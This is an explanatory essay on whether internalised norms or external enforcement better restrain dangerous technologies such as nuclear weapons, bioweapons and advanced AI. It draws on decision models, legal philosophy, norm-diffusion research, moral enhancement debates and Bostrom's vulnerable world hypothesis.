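# Internalised norms and external enforcement as limits on dangerous technologies

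## What norms, internalised norms and enforcement are

Some technologies give a state, a firm or a small group the means to kill very large numbers of people. Nuclear and biological weapons are the familiar examples, and many researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence will become another. Treaties, laws, professional codes and company policies all set limits on such technologies, but a single breach could cause a catastrophe. Many people may be able to commit such a breach, and inspectors and intelligence services can watch only some of the places where it might happen.

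Writers disagree about what makes the limits hold. Some give most of the credit to people and states who do not want to cross them. Others give it to external enforcement, which means making people or states comply through inspection, penalties, denial of materials or force, whether or not they agree with the rule. A third group thinks that law and norms depend on each other. The disagreement is mostly about how much norms and enforcement can each contribute, and few of those who emphasise norms claim that norms are enough on their own.

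### Three sources of restraint

A biologist who could make a forbidden pathogen may refrain because she fears prison, because she fears her colleagues would shun her, or because she thinks making it is wrong. In the last case, she would refrain even if no one could find out. Her conduct looks the same to an observer in all three cases, and people often use the word "norm" for both the fear of colleagues and the private conviction.

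A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. People who break it lose standing. Strong disapproval that attaches to an activity, a weapon or the people involved with it is stigma. An internalised norm is one that people follow because they accept it as right, even when breaking it would benefit them and nobody would find out. A biologist can be restrained by formal penalties, loss of standing or her own acceptance of a rule. Only acceptance is internal, because her colleagues' disapproval is as external to her as a fine until she comes to share their view.

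### A simple decision model

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the three combine. An actor breaks a limit when

G > p(F + R) + M

where G is the gain from the breach, p the chance that others find out, F the formal penalty, R the loss of standing and M the inner cost, that is, the guilt or shame of having done it. The inner cost stands outside the bracket because nobody has to catch the actor for her to pay it.

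Let G be 100, p be 0.05, F be 500 and R be 300. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 800, or 40, so M must be at least 60 to prevent the breach. If p rises to 0.2, the expected penalty becomes 160 and M can be zero. The expected penalty is enough on its own once p reaches 0.125. A government that could not raise p above 0.05 would have to raise F from 500 to 1,700 to prevent the breach without relying on conscience. Verification, which means checking by inspection, monitoring or intelligence whether parties keep an agreement, works by raising p. Where p is close to zero, preventing a breach depends almost entirely on M.

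The model derives from the economist Gary Becker's treatment of crime as a choice under risk. In *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, Grasmick and Bursik (1990) extended Becker's approach from legal penalties to embarrassment before others and shame before oneself. They also noted that friends and colleagues can find out things the police never discover, which the formula's single p does not capture. If colleagues in the example have a 0.2 chance of noticing while the authorities still have 0.05, the expected penalty is 25 + 60 = 85, and the inner cost needed to prevent the breach drops from 60 to 15.

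Grasmick and Bursik tried to measure the effects of shame, loss of respect and legal penalties in the same survey. In 1985 interviewers asked about 360 adults in a city in the American Southwest about cheating on tax, stealing something worth less than $20 and driving after drinking. Respondents rated how likely they were to feel guilty, to lose the respect of people who mattered to them and to get caught, and how big a problem each would be. Shame and legal penalties were both associated with a lower stated intention to commit each of the three offences. With the other threats held at the middle of their scales, the predicted chance that someone intended to cheat on tax fell from about 24% at the lowest level of expected shame to about 1% at the highest; for legal penalties it fell from about 17% to 2%. For theft, legal penalties had a larger effect than shame. Loss of respect had no statistically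 significant effect of its own on any offence, though the three fears tended to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Tibbetts (1997), in *Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions*, asked university students separately about the shame they would feel if others found out and if nobody did. The private kind lowered their intentions both to drive drunk and to shoplift. Both studies measured stated intentions about minor offences, not decisions about weapons, but they suggest that M is real and separate from the fear of exposure.

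It can also change. *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law* (Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey, 1991) compared residents of Oklahoma City before and after a campaign against littering. Between 1982 and 1989, the share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty about littering rose from 37% to 67%, while the share who expected to litter fell only from 39% to 31%. The study had no comparison city, so it cannot show how much of the change the campaign caused. Because reported guilt rose much more than expected littering fell, questionnaire answers may not measure M directly.

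Conduct is better evidence of an internalised norm than professed guilt. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 participants and found that 55–70% obeyed an arbitrary rule even though obeying left them worse off and breaking it carried no penalty. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes rule-following more broadly to a sincere belief that rules are legitimate and a wish to live up to what others expect, so even here acceptance is mixed with a social motive. The other 30–45% broke the rule, a rate that is tolerable for littering but not for a technology with which one defector, meaning a person, firm or state that breaks a limit others observe, could do irreparable harm. The stakes also differ, however, and many people who would ignore a pointless rule in an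 experiment would balk at mass murder.

The formula has three gaps. It assumes that the actor is able to commit the breach, so it has no term for denial of materials. It also treats its terms as independent, although a payment, fine or control may weaken a person's own motive to comply, which economists call crowding out. The largest gap concerns M. Putting conscience on the same scale as a fine implies that a large enough gain will always outweigh it. Grasmick and Bursik defend this implication, arguing that if internalisation made a breach impossible, people would never do what they think is wrong. Still, there are some acts that most people never weigh up at all. Someone who has fully internalised the norm against poisoning a reservoir does not compare the gain with the guilt, or pay attention to whether the reservoir is guarded. A norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden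 act as an option is called a taboo.

### Following a rule without weighing it

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of people who follow rules for reasons other than fear. John Austin had analysed laws as threats backed by sanctions, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. Hart objected that such theories overlook people who do what a rule requires because the rule requires it. He called that attitude the internal point of view. According to Shapiro's 2006 essay *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a person takes it towards a rule when she intends to conform, criticises those who do not, accepts such criticism as legitimate and expresses it in words like "ought" and "wrong". The bad man may conform just as faithfully, but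 he has no complaint against a neighbour who breaks the rule and goes unpunished.

Accepting a rule, in Hart's sense, is broader than internalising it. He allowed that people may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to conform, even if they find it morally objectionable. Shapiro gives the example of judges who apply the law to collect their pay. A company that keeps a safety rule because it expects long-term profit from doing so can therefore take Hart's internal point of view without having internalised the norm, since it would lose its reason to comply if secretly breaking the rule became more profitable. Philosophers have not settled what the internal point of view consists of. In *The Internal Point of View*, Kaplan (2022) thinks that an adequate account was still missing six decades after Hart wrote.

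Hart argued that a legal system cannot consist entirely of "bad men" who care only about avoiding punishment, because at least its officials must accept its rules. Inspectors who cared only about their own punishment would need other inspectors to watch them, who would need watching in turn. External enforcement therefore depends at some level on people who do their duty unwatched.

*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) makes a similar distinction in political science. Under a logic of consequences, actors choose the option with the best expected results, while under a logic of appropriateness they work out what their role requires in the situation. An officer who refuses an unlawful order because officers do not do such things is following the second logic. *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen and March, 2004) adds that people follow the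 rules of their role because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

March and Olsen think that most political action contains some of both, and they set out four ways in which scholars have related them:

- The clearer logic prevails, so that calculation wins where interests are plain and duties vague, and duty wins where it is the other way round.
- One logic settles the large question and the other fills in the details.
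- Actors begin by calculating and, as experience accumulates, acquire identities and rules that take over from calculation.
- Either logic is a special case of the other. The decision model takes this route when it turns duty into a cost and calls it M.

The developmental version matters most for new technologies. In this version, a limit that states or firms adopt from self-interest could become one they no longer question. But that change takes experience, which states and firms don't yet have with a new technology.

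### How a norm spreads among states

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) similarly describes how states move from arguing about a norm to following it out of habit. It divides the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

In the first stage, emergence, campaigners whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker changed by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and to bring about the first Geneva Convention. Most norms need a critical mass of support before they spread by themselves, which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put at no less than about a third of all states. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. In this second stage,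 the cascade, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to conform and to be esteemed by their peers. Diplomatic censure and material sanctions also push them to adopt it. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm is so taken for granted that public debate about it ends. For example, hardly anyone now asks whether medical personnel should have immunity in war.

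Finnemore and Sikkink generalised this scheme from cases, several of them famous successes, and they stress that many norms never reach the tipping point. One example is the campaign against alcohol, which many suffrage campaigners also ran. They also concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip.

States that join during the cascade are mostly motivated by standing, which falls under R rather than M in the decision model. A government that signs a ban to protect its reputation has much less reason to comply in secret than in public, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of internalisation. A cascade can also happen without every state taking part. Sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by December, although the United States stayed out. A mine ban still prevents injuries when some states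 refuse to join, but other norms can fail without particular states, which Finnemore and Sikkink call critical. Where one defector could cause a catastrophe, every state with the capability is critical in that sense.

Internalised norms are also hard to detect. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in people's excuses. American officials, for example, felt obliged to explain why they still needed landmines in Korea, which showed that they recognised a norm against using them. A fully internalised norm produces no such excuses, because nobody raises the subject. Silence may therefore mean either that a norm is fully internalised or that no one was tempted to break it.

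### What it means for a state to internalise a norm

Because a state has no conscience of its own, saying that it has internalised a norm is shorthand for a claim about its leaders, public, armed forces or laws. These differ in how well they uphold the norm under pressure.

Leaders' beliefs come closest to M. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders follow some norms because they want to think well of themselves, which is why campaigners single them out by name. Such a belief affects what a leader does in secret as well as in public, but its influence is lost when that leader leaves office.

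Public opinion restrains leaders through their fear of it. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) review research on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and note that scholars attribute it either to leaders coming to find nuclear use unthinkable themselves or to leaders fearing that their publics would reject it as immoral. That literature counts both as "normative" restraint, but for a leader who fears the voters the penalty is R, and it depends on the voters finding out. Public revulsion can therefore weigh heavily on a decision to drop a bomb but do far less to restrain a weapons programme that the public has never heard of.

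Military routine can restrain the use of a weapon even if nobody feels, at the moment of decision, that using it would be wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink identify professional training and repeated practice as ways that norms become internalised. If no unit trains with a weapon, no plan calls for it and no depot holds it, a leader who wants to use it in a crisis has to overcome an organisation that isn't prepared to do so. But routine can equally well prepare a military to use a weapon. Goddard and Larkin note that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote detailed plans for nuclear war throughout the Cold War, when the nuclear taboo is supposed to have taken hold.

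Domestic law outlasts the leaders who passed it and gives reluctant officials something to cite. When a legislature makes it a crime to build a weapon that the state has renounced by treaty, the state has in one sense internalised the norm. For the individual scientist or officer, though, the statute is a formal penalty like any other, so a rule can be internal to the state but external to nearly everyone who works for it. A government that controls the prosecutors may also exempt its own secret work.

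People who sincerely accept a norm can still argue about what it allows. Goddard and Larkin criticise much of the research for treating norms as fixed barriers, when people usually hold several at once and dispute which of them applies. A leader who believes that killing civilians is wrong may still order a nuclear strike if an adviser persuades him that a new, more accurate warhead will not kill them.

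## The case for relying on internalised norms

Several writers think governments and professions should rely more on sincere acceptance of norms, although it is an imperfect safeguard. Some doubt that laws work well on people who resent them, or that rulebooks can keep up with new designs. Others fear technologies so easy to misuse that no police force could watch everyone able to do so.

### Making developers want safe designs

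In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum divides the ways of influencing AI researchers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures constrain or reward researchers so that they choose safe and socially useful designs even if they would rather not. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to choose such designs. He thinks that earlier research concentrated on extrinsic measures, and that intrinsic measures are "at least as important".

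His main argument is that people's reactions to a law can decide whether it works. A government that bans a design assumes that some developers want to build it, so it must also arrange inspections and punishments. How much enforcement it needs depends on how developers react to the ban. Most dog owners clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce the laws that require it. By contrast, some people believe that a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag would lead to more burnings, because people would burn flags to protest the suppression of free speech.

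Neither example applies easily to dangerous technologies. Dog owners may clean up because their neighbours can see them and would disapprove, rather than because of conscience, and those who ignore the law cause only a nuisance. The flag example is a guess about an amendment that the United States has never adopted, and it concerns an offence that people commit as an act of public defiance. Few people would build a dangerous system to protest the law against it, though a resentful developer might hide the work or move it abroad. The examples do support the more modest claim that two laws with identical penalties can produce very different levels of compliance. Experimenters have tested a version of this claim with fines.

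Baum also lists measures aimed directly at motives. AI researchers could cultivate norms among themselves, hear from people they respect, be addressed in terms that appeal to them, or stigmatise harmful work. Stigma belongs on this list less clearly than the others, because it is a social penalty and may not change what a developer wants. Baum had little research on AI developers, so he argued mostly from other fields, such as environmental protection.

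### Rulebooks, engineers and auditors

A design can comply fully with a rule and still be dangerous. In *Regulation or Responsibility?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2006) considers how society should respond to engineering disasters such as the Paddington train crash in London, when victims call for tighter control and engineers ask for more trust.

He takes the case for detailed rules seriously. A rule that sets how many sprinklers a ship must have per metre preserves the lessons of past fires. It also sets a minimum for every shipyard and is easy for inspectors to check. But the next ship may not resemble the last one, and a rule written for a whole industry will miss what is peculiar to one design. Engineers also tend to treat such rules as paperwork, to be completed without "buying in" to the aim of reducing risk. Once somebody else has decided what safety requires, an engineer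 who has met the code has little reason to keep asking whether the ship is safe.

British regulators had already moved away from detailed rules, partly because of the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when fire and explosions on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people. The Health and Safety Executive, the main safety regulator, began to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Offshore operators had to prepare a safety case arguing that they had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under this approach, a designer may put a firewall in an unusual place but has to show that it is safe there. Coeckelbergh regards this as an improvement, but notes that companies find it hard to know what "reasonably practicable" means, that some would prefer to be told what to do, and that others may abuse the freedom.

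He also sees dangers in relying on engineers' consciences alone. The designer of an airbag may reason that it saves lives overall, even though it can injure very short people who must sit close to it. Unlike doctors, engineers seldom meet the people their designs hurt. And because nobody knows how many engineers are morally mature enough to act well unprompted, he thinks it reasonable for society to regulate them.

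Coeckelbergh concludes that we need not choose between regulation and responsibility. The law may help an engineer act on her conscience, because she can point to a legal requirement when arguing with a manager about costs. He recommends rules that leave room for professional judgement, and training in what he calls moral imagination. This is the ability to notice that a design raises a moral question, think of alternatives, and picture what a failure would be like for its victims. He offers no measurements of whether such training works, and calls for research on what encourages moral imagination in practice.

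One of Coeckelbergh's examples supports outside control more than he allows. By his account, an engineer knew that the signal involved in the Paddington crash was unsafe and told the people in charge, who did nothing. Coeckelbergh takes this as a reason to give engineers more autonomy. But the engineer already had a sense of responsibility, and needed someone with the power and the will to make the managers act. An outside inspector might have done that.

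Coeckelbergh draws part of his case against control from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), which consists of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to teaching, medicine and policing, and had chosen indicators that were easy to measure. This gave schools a reason to pick the examination board with the easiest papers, and hospitals a reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more. Police officers spent so long preparing each case in the required form that they brought fewer criminals to court. By the same reasoning, a laboratory whose funding depended on completed safety forms would get better at completing them without necessarily becoming safer.

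Coeckelbergh complains that O'Neill's remedy, a margin for self-governance, is vague, but O'Neill does give a little more detail. Under what she calls intelligent accountability, professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. Her claim that audit damages trust is weaker. She points out that reports of mistrust grew as audit spread, but the timing alone can't show that audit was the cause, and she herself warns that opinion polls are a poor guide to whom people really trust.

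In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives audit more credit. Managers behave better when they know that an auditor's criticism will have consequences for them, and investors who could never check a company's books themselves gain some evidence about whom to trust. She still thinks tick-box systems can make people attend to the boxes instead of the patient. Her objection is to bad audit, and she wants research on which forms of audit make people more trustworthy.

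### Who controls the controllers

Hart argues that officials must accept the rules of their own legal system, and a similar argument appears in the debate about audit. Coeckelbergh warns that the hierarchy of controllers could be endless, and O'Neill thinks that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

A partial answer is to have the controllers check one another, so that none goes unchecked. Courts can try inspectors, legislatures can question ministers, and rival states can inspect each other's laboratories. Suppose one inspector in ten would sign a false report for a bribe. If two inspectors from independent services both have to sign, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a hundred. But if both work for a minister who wants the false report and can ruin their careers, the second signature adds little protection.

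Mutual checking therefore reduces how much honesty a system needs from any one person, but not to zero. Someone has to keep the checkers independent, even when they could gain by letting the checkers collude, and those people must restrain themselves. The argument doesn't show that everyone else needs the same restraint. A country with honest inspectors could in principle control a population of Holmes's "bad men", who obey the law only to avoid punishment.

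### Stigma against AI

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller puts more weight on public anger than on engineers' consciences. In 2023 he predicted that a moral backlash could slow AI more than the harshest regulation. He thought it might prevent developers from building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2043.

Miller expects the anger to begin with visible harms, as office workers lose their jobs, sexual uses of AI disgust the public, and criminals or terrorists use AI to kill. Once enough people regard AI research as evil, he expects researchers to leave, because they are used to admiration, have little practice at being hated and could earn good money in computer games or cybersecurity. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would begin to avoid AI. The disgust would spread by association, so a large corporation's share price would fall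 until it sold or closed its AI laboratory. Banks, landlords and suppliers of computing power would withdraw for the same reason.

He was making a forecast, and he took no position in the essay on whether the backlash would be good. In the discussion that followed, he said he would probably argue in later essays that it might be a good way to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Readers objected that AI is too profitable for stigma to stop it. One compared it to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it grows large enough. Companies profit from even small improvements in a system that reads text, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and "doing AI" is hard to define. Human cloning, which governments restricted, offered uncertain gains and needed specialised experiments that were harder to hide. Miller replied that the benefits of general AI are speculative, though he accepted that narrower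 systems have clearer ones. He also argued that stigma changes what people believe about benefits. He said that intelligence research and behaviour genetics had also promised great benefits until political hostility crushed them.

Those fields are awkward examples for him. Elsewhere in the essay he says their researchers have worked under attack for decades and have learned to cope, since mostly the stubborn and thick-skinned remained. On that account, stigma shrank the fields without ending them and left the people who minded disapproval least. That would be a bad result for a technology that a single defector could use to cause a catastrophe.

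Another reader expected at least one government to develop general AI for national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only significant contender at the time, so it was up to American companies to stop driving the race. That answer works only while no other country can continue development alone.

In the decision model, stigma raises R, the loss of standing. It can also raise p, because people who think a neighbour's work is evil are more likely to report it. Miller makes this point too, and he doesn't present stigma as a substitute for law. He thinks the horrors of gas in the First World War made it easier to ban chemical weapons, and that moral objections to human cloning in the 1990s helped governments to restrict it. A fading stigma can likewise undo a law, as happened with cannabis in the United States.

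### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Researchers might also decide for themselves that some things should not be invented. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called this relinquishment in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He wanted people to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

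Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain, but he feared that knowledge alone might be enough to use the newer technologies, and anyone can copy knowledge. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing these technologies for profit. He considered building defences but decided that they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, so he saw relinquishment as the only realistic option.

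Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so the United States would have been creating threats to itself by developing them. A state that gives up a weapon because of this security calculation has not necessarily internalised a norm against it, and might return to the weapon if the calculation changed.

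Joy also retells the history of the atomic bomb, which gives reason not to rely on scientists' scruples. Many physicists joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some felt that perhaps they should stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, argued for continuing. His stated reason was that the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons, though Joy suspects that momentum is the better explanation. Some of the scientists then proposed demonstrating the bomb instead of dropping it on a city, but they failed too. Their moral doubts came late and did not affect the decision.

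Joy wanted to combine individual conscience with verification on an "unprecedented scale", covering companies as well as governments, and admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so. The oath would therefore give scientists a reason to refuse dangerous work and provide inspectors with informants. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in 2000, dismissed his thoughts about relinquishment as unrealistic.

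### Changing people's motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu share the fear that science is putting mass killing within the reach of individuals, but they doubt that people's present moral motives are good enough to prevent it. They first made the argument in 2008 and developed it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their critic John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims on which it rests, which are in outline:

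1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress allows small groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as the Earth's, some people will want to do so unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Enhancement on that scale is not yet possible and is unlikely to become possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and making people cleverer would add to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

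Persson and Savulescu have in mind biomedical methods, such as drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic or just. They would make such methods compulsory if safe and effective ones ever existed. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains that the argument also covers slower disasters, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which continue because people are too apathetic to change their behaviour.

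The third claim explains why they want to go so far. If one person in a hundred million would use a weapon capable of ending civilisation, a population of eight billion contains about eighty such people. Moral education that halved the proportion would still leave about forty. To bring the expected number below one, the proportion would have to fall below one in eight billion. Not all of the eighty could get the weapon, but the easier it becomes to make, the closer to universal the norm has to be.

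Harris rejects the first claim. His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit and probably saved all 290 people on board within minutes. But Schuringa could only save them because he happened to be sitting nearby, whereas an attacker can choose the time and place. The example shows that doing great good is sometimes quick, but not that it is as easy as doing great harm.

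Harris's main objection is that such a treatment would take away freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that our freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Closing that gap would take away virtue too, because "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubts that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as horror at someone who tortures people we love. He would rather rely on upbringing, education, and laws that give people reasons to refrain from wrongdoing without making it impossible. As evidence that these methods work, he cites the decline of racism over the last hundred years. Yet by his own account a minority still holds virulently racist views, and a minority is enough to cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction.

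Persson and Savulescu answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that the objection fails on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, enhancement would simply cause them to do what they think good more often, as a morally perfect person already does. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment could be completely effective, because their freedom would limit its effect.

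The God Machine is a thought experiment about a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents those that would lead to atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies taking away the freedom they would lose. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. But as Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, anyone who appeals to the freedom to do wrong still has to explain why it matters more than people behaving morally. That is difficult when the wrong would be a massacre. States already imprison people who plan bombings, which takes away far more of their freedom than blocking a single decision would.

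The God Machine is a form of external enforcement, since it works whether or not anybody agrees with the rule. Compulsory treatment is harder to classify, because the motive it produced would be internal but the state would have put it there by force. The officials who decided what counted as moral would also have to be trustworthy before anyone had treated them. Timing is a practical difficulty too. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, note Harris's worry that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay life-saving research, and add that it could also delay the development of moral enhancement.

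### Where norms are necessary and whether they suffice

The strongest argument that norms are necessary is that penalties have little effect on hidden conduct. The clearest example is a researcher who can do dangerous work from published knowledge, without having to buy rare materials or hide a large plant. A new way to detect the work, or control over an ingredient it requires, would make norms less necessary.

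Internal motives are also necessary, at least among the people who design new systems, because rule-makers cannot foresee every danger. A regulator can demand a safety case but cannot know in advance what should go into it. The designers therefore have to look for dangers that the law does not mention, though caring about safety does not guarantee that they will find them.

No enforcer stands above states, so something else has to restrain the strongest ones. Joy recounts how the United States proposed in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, to put nuclear weapons work under international control. The historian Richard Rhodes suggests that Bernard Baruch doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, although Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. No higher authority could make either power comply. But the restraint need not be a norm, since fear of retaliation or self-interest might be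 enough.

Surveillance reduces liberty, which is a reason to prefer norms where they work but not evidence that they work. This objection is strongest against preventive policing, in which a government watches everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. But relying on norms can also threaten liberty. Miller's backlash would turn neighbours into informers, and Persson and Savulescu would make moral treatment compulsory.

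The most secure argument that internalised norms are necessary is that enforcers themselves need self-restraint, a need that better inspection technology does not remove. But this argument applies to few people, and someone who favours strict enforcement can accept all of it.

None of these arguments shows that norms are sufficient. Persson and Savulescu come closest, since an enhancement that worked on everyone would prevent deliberate attacks, but they concede that no such enhancement exists. It also would not prevent accidents. Joy feared that self-replicating machines could escape through a simple laboratory mistake, which even a well-meaning researcher could make.

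## The case for relying on enforcement

Persson and Savulescu hoped that changing human motives would protect against the few people who would commit mass murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries about the same few people but thinks that changing motives would give only partial protection. He looks instead to police who can stop an attack before it happens, and to institutions that can make states cooperate.

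### Bombs made of glass and batteries

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes reactors and bombs possible. Luckily, a bomb requires several kilograms of scarce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed university physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden them. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people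 seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities, even if almost everyone else sincerely abhorred mass murder.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people and states have the usual wide range of motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is heading towards making destruction so easy,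 and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Neither conscience nor the threat of punishment deters them. In the decision model, they gain more from breaking the norm than they would lose from any penalty, even if they are certain to be caught. Bostrom is therefore arguing for enforcement that physically prevents the act.

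He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

- restrict technological development;
- change people's motives, so that the population no longer contains the usual range;
- build up preventive policing;
- establish global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He sees more sense in avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build, though this would mostly just delay the danger.

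Bostrom's argument against relying on changed motives is partly mathematical. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation, because that depends on how destructive the technology is. Suppose the number required is between 1 and 8,000, with each tenfold increase equally likely. Halving the group to 4,000 then prevents the catastrophe only if the number required is above 4,000. The probability of that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8%, which fits Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

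Norms look more effective in the same calculation if they change more people. Reducing the group from 8,000 to 8 would prevent the catastrophe in about 77% of cases. The figure of 8,000 also already reflects the effect of existing norms, without which the group might be much larger. Still, Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could shrink the group enough.

Bostrom is more hopeful that good motives can limit a dangerous technology when few actors are able to use it. When a new technology still requires rare expertise, laboratories can screen the people they hire. If only a handful of states could launch a devastating first strike, it would help greatly if even some of them became more peaceful. Bostrom also recommends maintaining the global taboo on biological weapons, so he wants to keep norms alongside policing without depending on them.

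### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that each of N actors has the same chance, q, of crossing a line, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them crosses it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999^N.

| Number of actors | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
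| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A norm that is 99.9% reliable for each actor is thus fairly safe among ten governments but unsafe among a thousand laboratories. Making the norm ten times more reliable does not reduce the overall risk if the number of capable actors also grows tenfold. The risk also accumulates over time. If ten governments each have a 0.1% chance of a breach every year, the chance of at least one breach over a century is 63%.

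Treating breaches as independent is a simplification. If one attack gives other people the idea, breaches will tend to cluster. For the same q, clustering lowers the chance of any breach at all but raises the chance of several.

Enforcement can improve these odds in two ways. It can reduce N by denying people materials or equipment. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Enforcement can also stop attempts. Police who intercept 90% of attempts lower the risk as much as a norm that makes people a tenth as likely to try. With a thousand actors, either measure reduces the 63% to about 10%, and both together reduce it to about 1%. The arithmetic shows the danger of relying on a norm alone, but it doesn't show that policing is the better remedy. Policing is better only if governments can improve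 their interception rate more easily than anyone can change the most dangerous people.

### Stopping people before they act

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. In it, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

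Governments could not build such a surveillance system in the days or hours after somebody published a recipe for mass destruction. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever next came to power. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. He suggests that the system might require the permission of several independent parties to operate, and might hide identities until investigators needed them. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice, and he does not claim that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers.

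False alarms are another problem. If there were 8,000 would-be attackers among eight billion people, a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 800,000 of them, or a hundred for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning innocent people in that proportion after a few great cities had been destroyed, but the public almost certainly wouldn't accept it before any such attack. Some of the innocent people imprisoned might also become enemies of the state that imprisoned them.

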